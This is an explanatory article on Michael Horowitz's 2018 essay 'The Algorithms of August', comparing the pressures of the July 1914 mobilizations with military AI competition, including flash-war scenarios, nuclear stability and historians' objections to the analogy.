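# "The Algorithms of August": Michael Horowitz's 1914 analogy for the AI arms race

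## Horowitz's essay and the mobilizations of 1914

The American political scientist Michael C. Horowitz published *The Algorithms of August*, an essay about military competition in artificial intelligence (AI), in the magazine *Foreign Policy* on 12 September 2018. Its title alludes to *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of the opening month of the First World War. Through that title, the essay has become associated with a comparison between the fear of falling behind in AI and each European government's fear in the summer of 1914 that its enemies might get their armies to the frontier first. If the comparison holds, competition in AI could help turn a political crisis into a war that nobody intended.

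Horowitz is a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, where he directs Perry World House, a center for global affairs. From 2022 to 2024 he was Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense for Force Development and Emerging Capabilities.

### The argument of the essay

Horowitz predicts that an AI arms race is coming but argues that most people have the wrong picture of it. He thinks it unlikely to be the face-off between the United States and China that the press described, because AI is software, whereas states have previously raced over hardware such as battleships and nuclear weapons.

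He also classes AI as a general-purpose technology, one with uses across the whole economy, like the combustion engine or electricity. Competition to develop such a technology will be broad, and the line between its civilian and military uses will blur. Horowitz used the example of image recognition elsewhere that year. Much the same software can label holiday photographs or pick out objects in video from a military drone. He therefore expects many AI arms races instead of one, as governments and sometimes violent non-state groups write their own algorithms or adapt commercial ones for particular jobs.

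Private companies were paying for most AI development. Horowitz cited a McKinsey Global Institute estimate that the private sector in North America invested $15 billion to $23 billion in AI in 2016, more than ten times what the US government spent on unclassified AI programs that year. The largest share came from companies such as Google and Microsoft. During the Cold War, by contrast, government investment led to technologies such as GPS and the internet, which companies then built on. The figures are now a decade old and out of date, but they explain why Horowitz doubted that the competition could be limited to two governments.

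China said that it already held more than 20 percent of AI patents, and it planned an AI sector worth $150 billion by 2030. Horowitz argued that Canada, France, Singapore and other countries with advanced technology sectors could also make great strides, or build on others' advances. He concluded that as AI spreads, more countries gain a stake in regulating it, but more governments also gain reasons to act alone. A treaty among twenty capable states is harder to reach and easier to abandon than one between two rivals.

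The print version of Horowitz's essay was three pages long and had a blunter subtitle, which said that both the United States and China "could be left in the dust." The Berkeley political scientist Steve Weber also looked beyond the two leaders. In *The U.S. Versus China . . . Versus the Rest?*, from July 2018, he suggested that the two machine-learning superpowers' relations with everyone else might matter more than the race between them.

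### The longer article of May 2018

Four months before the essay, Horowitz had worked through the same ideas at length in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. He asked who gains from being first, and argued that a first-mover advantage lasts only as long as rivals cannot copy the innovation and that technologies with commercial uses spread faster than purely military ones. Railways are one of his examples. In the nineteenth century they let states mass troops and project power as never before, but the profit in shipping goods quickly drove the building of dense networks around the world, which made a lead in railways hard to keep.

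Armies also had to learn how to use new technology. Every European country had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time in the mid-nineteenth century, but the Prussian army was the first to work out how to combine them.

Horowitz then described two possible futures for military AI. In one, the important applications derive from commercial software, many countries acquire them, and the competition resembles the scramble for leadership in steel and chemicals around 1900. In the other, the most important applications have no civilian counterpart. Software that coordinates a whole battle might be an example. Such systems would be hard to imitate, and the early leaders would extend their lead.

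Horowitz expected rivalry to intensify whether AI advances were slow or quick to copy. A government will hurry to deploy AI if copying is slow, because it fears a rival's head start, and will have to move fast just to keep up if copying is quick. Progress in AI is also harder to observe than the construction of an aircraft carrier, so governments will tend to assume the worst about each other. This passage comes closer to the mood of 1914 than any other in Horowitz's 2018 writing.

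Horowitz also noted in the article that fighting at machine speed, with detection, decision and action too fast for a person to review each step, could make military operations much faster. He left the effect of AI on crises for later research, and took it up himself in *When Speed Kills*, his 2019 work on autonomous weapons.

### What the title can and cannot mean

Horowitz opens the essay by contrasting AI with battleships, which gives readers a reason to reject one obvious version of the 1914 analogy. Britain and Germany competed in building battleships before the First World War, and each could count the other's ships. The opening paragraphs don't discuss mobilization or escalation.

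Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes on military technology, later made this point with figures in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). He used the political scientist Michael D. Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race, which requires abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more rivals. By Wallace's figures, spending normally grows 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, but in an arms race growth exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25. The Anglo-German naval race is a classic case. Military AI did not come close to meeting this definition. One estimate put US defense spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. That estimate is crude because AI systems can't be counted the way ships or missiles can.

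To work, the analogy therefore has to rest on how governments behave in a crisis, when each suspects that the other is about to move and that moving second would be a disaster, rather than on stockpiles. Foreign Policy published an argument of that sort in the same issue, but it was by Scharre. In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), he pointed to stock markets, where trading algorithms that react in microseconds have caused sudden "flash crashes." Regulators can halt trading in a falling stock, but there is no equivalent way to halt fighting on a battlefield, so an accident between fast machines might grow into what he called a "flash war." In his introduction to the issue, the magazine's editor in chief, Jonathan Tepperman (2018), also credited Scharre with the warning about speed and accidental conflict. He grouped Horowitz's essay with another on cyber mercenaries, as studies of technologies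 that corporations develop for their own ends and that governments struggle to control.

"The Algorithms of August" takes its title, with one noun changed, from Barbara Tuchman's 1962 book *The Guns of August*. Tuchman describes the great powers' war plans, the days in which their governments put those plans into effect, and the first month of fighting, up to the eve of the Battle of the Marne. President John F. Kennedy read the book, and his brother Robert later recalled him saying during the Cuban missile crisis that October that he did not want to act in a way that would let someone write a comparable book called "The Missiles of October." Tuchman's title has since served as shorthand for statesmen sliding into a catastrophe that none of them chose.

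### From Sarajevo to general war

On 28 June 1914, Gavrilo Princip shot dead Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, and his wife Sophie in Sarajevo, Bosnia. Princip belonged to a secret organization that wanted to enlarge Serbia and detach Bosnia from Austria-Hungary. The historian Francis J. Gavin recounts in *Crisis Instability and Preemption* (2017) that it soon became clear that high-ranking Serbian officials, above all the head of intelligence, Dragutin Dimitrijević, had known of the plot and abetted it.

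The Austro-Hungarian government took more than three weeks to decide on its answer. The chief of the general staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, led a faction that wanted to crush Serbia for good, while the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, wanted to avoid a war. Germany promised its support in early July, and on 23 July Austria-Hungary delivered an ultimatum with a forty-eight-hour deadline. Gavin judges that any sovereign state would have found the terms difficult, if not impossible, to accept. Serbia accepted most of them, but not all, and Austria-Hungary declared war on 28 July.

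Vienna and Berlin hoped to keep the fighting in the Balkans, but Russia regarded itself as the protector of the Slavs and still resented Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia in 1908. Its leaders understood that a clash with Austria-Hungary probably meant war with Germany. Tsar Nicholas II wavered on 29 July between mobilizing against Austria-Hungary alone and mobilizing the whole army, and on 30 July he ordered general mobilization.

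On 31 July Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop mobilizing. On 1 August Germany and France ordered their own mobilizations within minutes of each other, and Germany declared war on Russia. It declared war on France on 3 August. The next day German troops crossed into Belgium, which lay on their route to France, and Britain entered the war. Five great powers were now at war, twelve days after Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia and thirty-seven days after the murders.

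In the decade before 1914, European diplomats had contained two crises over Morocco, one over Bosnia, and the Balkan Wars of 1912 and 1913. Scholars who wanted to know why diplomacy failed in July 1914 looked for something in the military situation that made escalation more likely, and many settled on the railways.

### How the railways rewarded the first mover

Mobilization means calling up an army and moving it to the frontier. In 1914 this meant putting hundreds of thousands of men, with their horses, guns and supplies, on trains that ran to a fixed timetable. As early as the 1840s, Prussia had seen that railways could be useful in war. The other powers set out to catch up after its quick victories in the wars of German unification between 1864 and 1871.

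Germany needed speed more than any other power because it expected to fight France and Russia at once. Under the plan that Field Marshal Alfred von Schlieffen drew up in 1905 and 1906, and that his successors revised, most of the German army would first defeat France while a smaller force held the east with Austria-Hungary's help. Trains would then carry the victorious troops east. The plan depended on Russia mobilizing slowly. Each day that Russia gained left Germany one day less to defeat France, so the tsar's mobilization order of 30 July put Germany under time pressure, whatever he intended by it.

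Strategists describe this as a lack of crisis stability. A crisis is stable when neither side gains by striking first. Suppose that a war costs a country 9 if it moves first and 10 if it moves second, and that holding back will preserve the peace unless the rival is already about to move. Moving first then makes sense only if the country is more than 90 percent sure that the rival is about to move. If moving first instead reduces the cost to 5, the country needs to be only just over 50 percent sure. Each side knows that the other can make the same calculation, which gives both more reason for suspicion. Attacking because the other side is believed to be about to attack is called pre-emption, and a government can do this without wanting war.

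The German war plan was, in Gavin's phrase, "an open secret," so the French and the Russians could see what a German head start would mean for them. Once one country began moving its army by train, its neighbors had to follow or risk defeat. This left less time for diplomacy, because waiting three days for a proposal to travel between capitals and win approval meant losing three days of mobilization. Governments that thought war likely had little reason to delay mobilizing.

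They also could not easily change course. Tuchman writes that on 1 August, Kaiser Wilhelm II received a report that Britain might keep France out of the war. He told his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the whole army east against Russia. Moltke replied that this was impossible because his staff had spent a year on the arrangements and an improvised deployment would produce a mob. The general who had run the German staff's railway section was so stung that he later wrote a book to show that the trains could have moved the army east. Even if he was right, the Kaiser had no second plan to choose, and he gave way.

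Students of war took from this history the idea of inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows because of steps that leaders did not expect to widen it. On the standard reading, Russia mobilized to protect Serbia and deter Austria-Hungary, which triggered a German attack on France through Belgium. Historians have since challenged much of that reading, including the idea that the war was inadvertent.

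Beliefs about warfare made the pressure worse. Many decision makers, though by no means all, thought the side that attacked first could strike a decisive blow, and they valued the offensive spirit as a way to build national feeling. Scholars call this the "cult of the offensive." It matters to the argument because governments act on the advantage they expect from moving first, even when the real advantage is much smaller, as soon became clear in the trenches.

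German leaders also had a longer-term worry. Their confidence rested on the size of their army and the speed of their railways, but France and especially Russia had ambitious plans to improve their own, and Germany's lead in mobilization might be gone in a few years. According to Gavin, scholars say German leaders reasoned that if war was bound to come, it was better to fight while they still had the advantage. This is a motive for preventive war, which a state fights to forestall a future shift in power. Unlike pre-emption, it doesn't require a belief that the enemy is about to attack. In July 1914 both motives favored going to war soon. Horowitz observed in May 2018 that a lead in railways was hard to keep once the technology had spread. German planners had drawn the same conclusion about their own lead, which, on the account Gavin reports, made them more willing to risk war before they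 lost it.

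## The case that AI could recreate the pressures of 1914

German planners in 1914 feared losing a lead they still held. Several writers on military AI think a similar fear could push governments into similar mistakes, and between them they describe four mechanisms. Each could operate alone, and some resemble 1914 much more closely than others.

### Weapons fielded too early

Scharre argued in *Killer Apps* (2019), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, that the widespread belief that countries are in an AI race is more dangerous to a country than falling behind. A government that expects its rivals to field a powerful system soon may cut short its own tests and field an unreliable one. Scharre imagines AI software that can break into an enemy's computer networks without detection. The first government to use it would gain a huge advantage, so a government that suspects a rival is building it too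 may deploy its own version early, even if the suspicion is wrong. This pressure doesn't depend on how much anyone spends, so it can exist even if, as Scharre maintains, military AI competition is not an arms race.

*International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) quotes a warning from Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn that the riskiest time comes immediately after AI makes a new capability possible. They call this the "break-in period," when errors and misunderstandings are relatively likely. Intense rivalry gives states a reason to deploy the technology before this period ends.

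Scharre's best-documented example, in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, is the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft with tilting rotors. Four crashes during its development killed 30 service members. Under schedule pressure, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard called vortex ring state, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The program manager blamed a funding deadline. The case shows that a military will skip tests when it is in a hurry, but not that fear of a foreign rival has the same effect.

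Poison gas is a better precedent on that point. Germany took an interest in chemical weapons partly because it feared French progress with them, and the weapons increased suffering on both sides without giving either much advantage. Horowitz and Scharre return to the example in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They suggest that competition may have hastened the introduction of gas and note that such pressures are usually highest just before and during a war.

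Scharre argues that even slow military bureaucracies can rush weapons into production before testing them. The F-35 fighter went into production before its first test flight, although the program took 25 years from conception to operational deployment. Armed forces also tolerate accidents that a commercial airline would not. Accidents caused nearly 32 percent of deaths among US service members between 2006 and 2020.

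This mechanism loosely matches Germany's worry in 1914 that French and Russian improvements would soon wipe out its lead in mobilization. That worry made German leaders readier to fight soon, but their trains worked, and nobody blames the war on a railway accident. Scharre instead expects governments to field bad equipment, which could then cause an accident in some later crisis.

### Speed and the removal of human checks

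Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without a person approving each attack. Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* focuses on their potential to speed up operations and to reduce human control over choices in battle. The two are connected because human approval takes time. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (2017), the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the political scientist Frank Sauer point out that a remotely controlled weapon always has a delay between the operator's command and the weapon's response. A weapon that needs no command avoids this delay, which gives it an advantage.

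Navies long ago accepted this reasoning for the narrow purpose of defending ships against missiles. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018), Nathan Leys describes the Phalanx, a last-ditch defensive gun on US Navy ships. Crews can set it to fire at incoming missiles automatically, because a ship might not survive the wait for human approval. Altmann and Sauer regard such guns as only precursors of autonomous weapons, because the guns repeat preset actions against objects in a fairly controlled setting. The danger arises if militaries extend the same argument from defending a ship to conducting a battle.

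Robert Work, then the US deputy secretary of defense, explained in 2016 how that could happen. He said the United States would delegate lethal decisions to machines only where events moved too fast for people to react, as in cyber or electronic warfare. But he conceded that a rival might be more willing to delegate, and that competition could then force the United States to reconsider. In another speech that year, he asked what the United States should do if its rivals' machines made decisions faster, "even if they're bad." Each government might prefer to keep people in control but give up that control because it expects others to do so.

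Strategists call this a security dilemma, in which what one state does for its own safety makes others less safe. In *A Million Mistakes a Second*, Scharre discusses the worst case, a Chinese idea called the "battlefield singularity," the point at which combat moves faster than human decisions. Political leaders would then find it hard to limit or stop a war.

The railway timetables of 1914 left little flexibility in a crisis. The general staffs had made their most important choices before it began, and once mobilization started, each day of delay put a country at a disadvantage. Horowitz and Scharre see a similar loss of flexibility in autonomous forces. An officer at a disputed border can follow an instruction to defend the country's claims without starting a war, but a commander who sends autonomous vehicles has to settle many of their responses in advance and may regret those settings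 when the crisis comes. They wrote this in 2021, when AI systems could not interpret broad guidance. Language models have since become much better at it, so this part of the argument is weaker than it was, although the time pressure remains.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgment or contrary evidence, can also undermine human checks that a government means to keep. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), by Horowitz, Scharre and the defense analyst Alexander Velez-Green, describes how American crews of the Patriot air-defense system shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The crews had the final say over firing, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question." Requiring a person to approve each shot offers little protection if that person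 has only seconds to decide and has learned to trust the system.

In 2017, Altmann and Sauer considered autonomous weapons not yet operational. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) describes rapid development and deployment of AI in weapons and command systems. Scharre expects the fastest and most dangerous adoption in cyberwarfare. He told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that cyberwarfare already moves at machine speed and, unlike fighting on land or at sea, doesn't have to wait for supplies.

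### Automated systems that meet an enemy's

Faster weapons are more worrying if their owners can't predict what they will do. Scharre's "flash war" is a warning that they can't, at least when two sides' systems react to each other. Altmann and Sauer give two civilian examples. In April 2011, two Amazon sellers' pricing programs reacted to each other and raised the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million before one of the sellers stepped in. On 6 May 2010, high-speed trading programs played an essential part in a sudden crash on the New York Stock Exchange. Circuit breakers, which suspend trading automatically, stopped it from going further.

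Circuit breakers work because a stock exchange has authority over everyone who trades on it. Nothing has that authority over two hostile states, so they would have to agree on a way to halt their machines, and each would have to trust the other to use it.

Altmann and Sauer ask readers to imagine two swarms of armed drones close to each other during a severe political crisis. Each swarm's software has a fraction of a second to react to signs of an attack, and if it waits, the swarm may be destroyed. It might mistake the glint of the sun for a rocket flame, or misread a sudden turn by the other swarm. If it counterattacks, the other side's software would then respond to a real attack. Neither side can test in advance how the two swarms would interact, because neither has the other's software. Altmann and Sauer don't expect this kind of escalation against an enemy that has no autonomous weapons.

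During the Cold War, people had time to check warnings of nuclear attack and catch the false ones. Both superpowers received false warnings, some caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds and one by training tapes accidentally fed into a warning system. In 1983, a Soviet system reported with the highest confidence that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, put the odds of a real attack at about even and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He had minutes to think because missiles take 10 to 30 minutes to arrive. Two swarms at close range would leave no time for such a judgment.

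Experience may not help much either. Leys argues that a perfectly predictable weapon would be easy for a more adaptable enemy to beat, so militaries will accept some unpredictability. They will also keep replacing their systems, so lessons from a clash between two old ones may not apply to the next generation.

In one of several crises Leys imagines, an American autonomous aircraft classifies a Chinese air-defense radar as hostile and attacks it. The clash destroys both machines, along with the records that might have explained what happened, and each government accuses the other of starting the fight. As the fighting spreads, the two sides knock out much of each other's satellite communications. The United States has already sent out autonomous submersibles with orders to sink Chinese warships, and can no longer reach them. Two weeks later the United Nations arranges a ceasefire, but one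 of the submersibles sinks a Chinese cruiser and China walks out of the talks.

In other scenarios, autonomy makes peace easier. A Russian air-defense battery shoots down a Turkish military jet carrying prominent politicians, and Moscow says the targeting software may have failed. Nobody can check this, but the claim gives the United States a reason not to go to war for its ally Turkey. In another scenario, an American drone rams a Chinese one in disputed airspace to protect a piloted fighter. No one dies, so neither public demands revenge. Leys suspects that governments would send out more patrols for the same reason, and that such crises might become more frequent but less dangerous.

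These thought experiments show that an accident between machines can be an excuse for peace or a cause of war, depending on what the governments want and whether they can still control their forces. They can't show which outcome is likelier.

The mechanism resembles the chain of mobilizations in 1914, when Russia mobilized in response to Austria-Hungary, and Germany in response to Russia. The comparison depends on that chain having been inadvertent, and historians dispute how far leaders, especially in Berlin and Vienna, knowingly risked a wider war. It is also weaker because people signed the mobilization orders over several days and could in principle have refused. The unreachable submersibles are more like the German army when Moltke told the Kaiser that he could not turn it around.

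### The fear of losing quickly

The fourth mechanism is that fear of an enemy's automated conventional forces could lead a government to make its nuclear weapons quicker to fire. Nuclear deterrence rests on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Horowitz and colleagues consider a government that fears a fast, heavily automated enemy could defeat its army, or disable its nuclear forces, before it had time to respond. Such a government might put its nuclear forces on higher alert, automate more of the launch process, let field commanders launch without asking the capital, or plan to strike first. Altmann and Sauer recall another response from the Cold War, launch on warning, which means firing before the enemy's warheads arrive. These measures all protect against a sudden defeat but leave less room to correct a mistake.

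A state with a secure arsenal has little reason to take such risks. Horowitz and colleagues therefore expect the danger to come mainly from states that doubt their ability to retaliate. They think AI is unlikely to make a disarming strike practical. An attacker would have to find and track every missile submarine, for example, and probably hit them all at almost the same time. Even one surviving weapon could destroy a city. But a government that wrongly believes its forces are vulnerable may still put them on alert.

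The Soviet Union provides an example of what a nervous nuclear power may do. According to former Soviet officers, it built a system called Perimeter that leaders could switch on in a crisis. If its sensors detected nuclear explosions on Soviet soil and it lost contact with the general staff, launch authority would pass to duty officers in a bunker. Accounts differ on how automatic the system was and whether it ever entered service. By these accounts, it was meant to calm Soviet leaders, who would not have to launch on an ambiguous warning if they knew retaliation was assured. Delegating launch authority can therefore reduce the pressure to shoot first, but it also removes safeguards against an accident.

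The other example, a KGB computer program called VRYAN, is less reassuring. The KGB developed it to track the balance of power with the United States and warn when a pre-emptive strike would be necessary. Intelligence officers tended to supply information that fitted their leaders' suspicions, so the program's assessments made those suspicions look well founded. In 1983, Moscow allegedly raised the readiness of some forces because it feared that a NATO exercise was cover for an attack.

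This is the closest of the four parallels with 1914. Germany expected to lose a war on two fronts unless it moved quickly, so it could not treat Russian mobilization as a mere precaution. Nuclear alerts can be misread in the same way. Horowitz and colleagues note that a country preparing a first strike might look much like one preparing to retaliate against an attack it expects. They also think automation could help by giving leaders better information and more time, and they leave open whether its overall effect on nuclear stability will be good or bad.

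### A worked illustration of reciprocal fear

In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), the economist Thomas Schelling studied the logic behind this mechanism. He asked whether a "multiplier" effect can make a surprise attack more likely as each side reacts to what the other fears, even if both are rational. The numbers below illustrate the problem and are not estimates of any real conflict.

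Suppose a country would lose 60 units by striking first, 100 by being struck first, and nothing if both sides wait. If *p* is the probability that the rival will attack, the expected loss from waiting is 100 × *p*. Striking first looks better once that exceeds 60, which happens when *p* is above 60/100, or 60 percent. Now suppose machine speed raises the loss from being struck first to 200, because the victim loses much of its force before its leaders can react. The threshold falls to 60/200, or 30 percent, even though the loss from striking first hasn't changed.

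The chance that a rival will attack out of fear adds to the danger. Suppose each government sees a 20 percent chance that the other wants war and will attack regardless, and a one in four chance that the other will attack out of fear if it does not want war. A quarter of the remaining 80 percent is another 20, so the total probability of attack is 40 percent. Both sides would wait under the old threshold of 60 percent, but under the new threshold of 30 percent both strike, even though each thought it 80 percent likely that the other did not want war.

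Each side can also work out that the other is making the same calculation. Its one-in-four estimate of the chance of attack was therefore too low, because even a peaceful rival with these fears will certainly strike. This gives each side even more reason to strike first. Promises of restraint do little to help, since a government planning a surprise attack would make them too.

The model assumes that both sides face the same potential losses and know what they are, and that each has only two options, striking or waiting. Real governments can also negotiate, move their forces out of danger or ask for an explanation. The fear also requires some initial doubt, because two governments will wait at either threshold if each is sure that the other has peaceful intentions and will not panic.

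The most important assumption is that machine speed increases the losses from being struck first but not the losses from striking first. If fast machines also let the victim hit back harder, and the losses from striking first doubled to 120, the threshold would return to 60 percent. If retaliation made those losses as large as the losses from being struck, no degree of suspicion would justify an attack. The result therefore depends largely on whether AI helps the attacker more than it helps the side that retaliates.

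### The expectation of a quick victory

Leaders act on what they believe these costs to be, and they can misjudge them when technology is new. In 1914, under the influence of the cult of the offensive, many decision makers expected an early blow to settle the war, but it lasted more than four years.

Horowitz and Scharre warn in their CNAS paper that AI could change leaders' beliefs about whether they can predict the outcome of a war, or win it. AI systems can do very well in a laboratory and then fail when conditions change, so a successful trial may not show how a system will perform in battle. Software is also harder to compare than regiments or ships, which makes it easier for both sides to believe they are stronger. AI could also have the opposite effect, since better intelligence might show a government that it would lose. Germany made a costly misjudgment about new technology in the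 Second World War, when it moved money from proven weapons into jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war.

Altmann and Sauer add that autonomous weapons may make an attack look more attractive, because the attacker risks fewer of its own soldiers, small drones cost little, and a swarm coming from many directions at once is hard to stop. In the illustration above, a government persuaded by this might put its loss from striking first at 40 instead of 60. With the loss from being struck first at 200, it would attack if it thought the chance of an enemy strike was just over 20 percent, even if its confidence in a quick victory was mistaken.

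## The case against the analogy

Most of these warnings rest on an account of July 1914 in which railway timetables and the fear of mobilizing second pushed governments into a war that diplomacy might have prevented. Historians have disputed that account for a century, and many now reject it. Other critics doubt that software resembles a railway, or that countries are racing over AI in any useful sense.

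### Timetables and political aims

Tuchman wrote that heads of state tried to back away from war but "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward." The British historian A. J. P. Taylor called this "war by timetable." Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues debate the claim at length in *New Light on 1914?* (2017). Marc Trachtenberg, of the University of California, Los Angeles, remarks there that the claim always had a certain appeal because it cleared political leaders of blame.

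Governments' behavior in the last days of peace counts against the idea that timetables dictated decisions. If they had, each government would have moved as soon as its generals asked. Instead, some gave up military advantages for political ones. According to 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War*, the French president, Raymond Poincaré, kept troops ten kilometers behind the border so that no stray clash could make France look like the aggressor. The German historian Fritz Fischer, who put most of the blame on his own country, argued that its political leaders preferred to let Russia mobilize first, despite their impatient generals, because German socialists and trade unionists would support a war of defense against the tsar. These delays show that politicians could overrule the timetable when they had a reason to, although the delays were too short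 to show that time was unimportant.

Gavin also puts politics first, writing that railways did not cause the war. France wanted Alsace and Lorraine back, Austria-Hungary feared Serbian nationalism, Germany's ambitions alarmed its neighbors, and Russia had ambitions of its own as the Ottoman Empire retreated. The belief that railways would help an attacker win quickly made governments more willing to risk war, but their reasons for fighting came from these rivalries. Gavin faults international relations scholars for inferring the likelihood of war from whether a weapon favors attack or defense.

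Scholars who agree that politics mattered most disagree about which countries' politics those were. Trachtenberg finds that French and Russian leaders thought much as the Germans did. On 6 August, with the war under way, Poincaré thought the worst outcome would be for Germany to accept American mediation, because the peace would leave Germany as strong as before. Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, replies in the same forum that Germany preferred a continental war to any negotiated settlement, whereas France and Russia mobilized because they saw war coming within days. He considers the exact order of the mobilizations a distraction.

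If Copeland is right, railways mattered mainly because Germany's lead in mobilization was shrinking, which gave its leaders a reason to want a war soon. The comparison with AI would then work much better as a warning about preventive war than about governments stumbling into war. But no consensus on the war's origins has lasted long. Luigi Albertini, whose study of them remains a standard work, held the German military planners ultimately responsible because their mobilization plans ensured war.

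The best reply to the historians is that a technology can cut diplomacy short without causing the quarrel. On 24 and 25 July, the Russian government decided on measures that would speed up a later mobilization. It tried to keep them secret, which Trachtenberg takes as a sign that it knew the risk. German intelligence found out, and on 28 July Moltke warned that Germany's military position was getting worse by the day.

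The next day, the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, learned that Russia had ordered a partial mobilization against Austria-Hungary. He had thought the Russians were bluffing. At three in the morning on 30 July, he demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated solution. Meanwhile, Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, offered to secure satisfaction for Austria-Hungary through mediation. On 31 July he went further and promised that if France and Russia rejected a reasonable German proposal, Britain would not support them. But Russia had ordered general mobilization the day before, and once Berlin knew of it, it was too late to negotiate.

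Trachtenberg calls the argument that mobilization cut diplomacy short powerful and "largely correct." But he adds that Bethmann became interested in a settlement only because Russia's preparations had convinced him that the threat of war was real. The same military measures therefore started the negotiations and ended them. Slower mobilization would have reduced the pressure to settle, even as it gave the diplomats more time.

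Gavin, too, grants that railways left less time for good decisions, but he blames institutions for failing to keep pace. Rivals had no equivalent of the United Nations where they could discuss their differences, allies had no NATO to coordinate their plans, and governments had no national security council to bring generals and civilians together. He thinks such bodies might have kept the underlying disputes from growing into a general war, even without settling them. The analogy then supports a narrower claim, that fast technology is dangerous when a serious political conflict already exists and governments have poor ways of talking to each other.

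Even a flawed history can make leaders careful. Tuchman's emphasis on timetables was mistaken, according to The National Interest's *The Great War*, but it was of considerable value during the Cuban missile crisis.

### Trains and software

In his chapter, Gavin asks whether we can learn anything about cyber capabilities, the tools for attacking and defending computer networks, from the railways of 1914. He finds four similarities. Both technologies mainly help other forces fight, grew out of civilian commerce, drew distant societies closer together, and speed up events. AI fits most of this description. The important exception is that software in an autonomous weapon chooses the target itself, whereas trains only took soldiers to the front.

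Because of these differences, Gavin calls the analogy "at best, an imperfect fit." He compares railways only with cyber capabilities, so extending his contrasts to AI is an inference, and some apply better than others.

If a country builds many new railway lines toward a border, its neighbors can see them and prepare, whereas cyber tools leave little to see. Military AI falls somewhere in between. A satellite can photograph a data center or a row of drones but not their software, and an update could change the drones' abilities overnight without changing how they look.

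Railways are also rigid, as Moltke told the Kaiser, whereas an attacker can adjust cyber tools during a battle. This contrast applies only partly to AI, because engineers can revise a system quickly while they have access to it, but not once it is out of contact, as with the submersibles in Leys's scenario.

The contrast in measurement applies almost completely to AI. Staff officers could compare two countries' tracks and rolling stock, and inspectors could later count tanks and missiles, which helped arms control calm fears of attack. Gavin doubts that anyone can count or verify cyber capabilities in this way. Scharre made the same point about AI in his October 2025 interview with Rodriguez. He said a government that sees three times as many aircraft on the other side may decide not to fight, but it has no good way to tell whose swarming algorithm is better without fighting a war.

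Only strong states could build and run a large railway system, while criminals and small groups can use cyber tools. AI again falls in between. Private companies build the most capable models, and anyone can adapt the ones they release openly, but a large automated force still requires the resources of a state. Ownership affects how easily a victim can identify an attacker. The origin of a troop train was obvious, but Gavin can imagine cyberattacks whose perpetrators are never identified. Cyberattacks carried out by AI would have the same problem. A drone leaves wreckage, but that may not show who sent it or whether it malfunctioned.

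These differences would affect how a crisis unfolds. General mobilization in 1914 was a definite step on a known date, and rival governments had war plans for responding to it. A change to military software has no such public moment. If a rival can't see the change, it can't order a countermove, so the change would not start a sequence like the one in 1914, when Russia's mobilization prompted Germany's.

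The same secrecy makes it harder to reassure an enemy. A government that stopped its trains in 1914 could have let foreign officers watch the stations. A government that switched off an automated attack mode today would have trouble proving that it had done so, or that it had not switched the mode back on an hour later. It also could not easily use hidden software to show resolve, whereas Russia's visible preparations in 1914 persuaded Bethmann to negotiate. Hidden capabilities make the probability of an enemy attack harder to estimate, and a nervous government is likely to overestimate it.

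Railways were less transparent in practice than Gavin's contrast implies. Russia tried to conceal its early preparations, but Germany discovered enough of them to be alarmed. The same could happen with military AI. An intelligence service might learn that a rival had changed its targeting software without learning what the change did.

Scharre thinks AI could also make some military preparations easier to see. In the months before Russia invaded Ukraine, he notes, satellite imagery and other intelligence gave the United States a clear view of what was coming. Along the Ukrainian front, drones make it hard for either army to gather troops for an assault without the other noticing. This visibility would reduce the advantage of surprise, which is an important reason to strike first. It would not necessarily prevent a war, since Russia invaded anyway. Governments could also still know little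 about what a rival's software can do, even if AI helps them track its troops.

### A race without a finish line

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre found that military AI failed the usual test for an arms race because governments were spending too little on it. The Pentagon's budget was about $700 billion, so normal growth of 5 percent would have added $35 billion. For AI to push total growth to 10 percent, Wallace's threshold for an arms race, spending on it would have had to rise by another $35 billion in a single year, from roughly $5 billion to $40 billion.

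The test is also limited because software is cheap next to battleships and could change warfare without making defense budgets grow at the rate Wallace had in mind. Scharre still warned about rushed deployment, as he had in *Killer Apps*, and he advised governments not to talk of an "AI arms race" because such talk could tempt rivals to take shortcuts on safety. He also borrowed a looser sense of the term from biology, where predator and prey may both evolve to run faster without either gaining on the other. Rival militaries could likewise automate to keep up with each other's speed.

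Scharre still held this view in 2025, when he told Rodriguez that the competition was "clearly not an arms race." He cited a Bloomberg estimate, by then a couple of years old, that AI accounted for about 1 percent of the US defense budget. He said that defense leaders who called AI their top priority were in fact putting the F-35 first. In his view, the contest was over adoption. He supposed that the leading American laboratories were six to twelve months ahead of the Chinese ones. But he put the US military at least five years behind the laboratories, and perhaps ten, a delay that leaves their lead with little military value.

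This weakens one parallel with Germany in 1914. Germany's lead was in trains and trained reservists that were already in place, so its generals could plan a campaign around it. Generals cannot plan around a lead in a laboratory until their own service has absorbed the technology.

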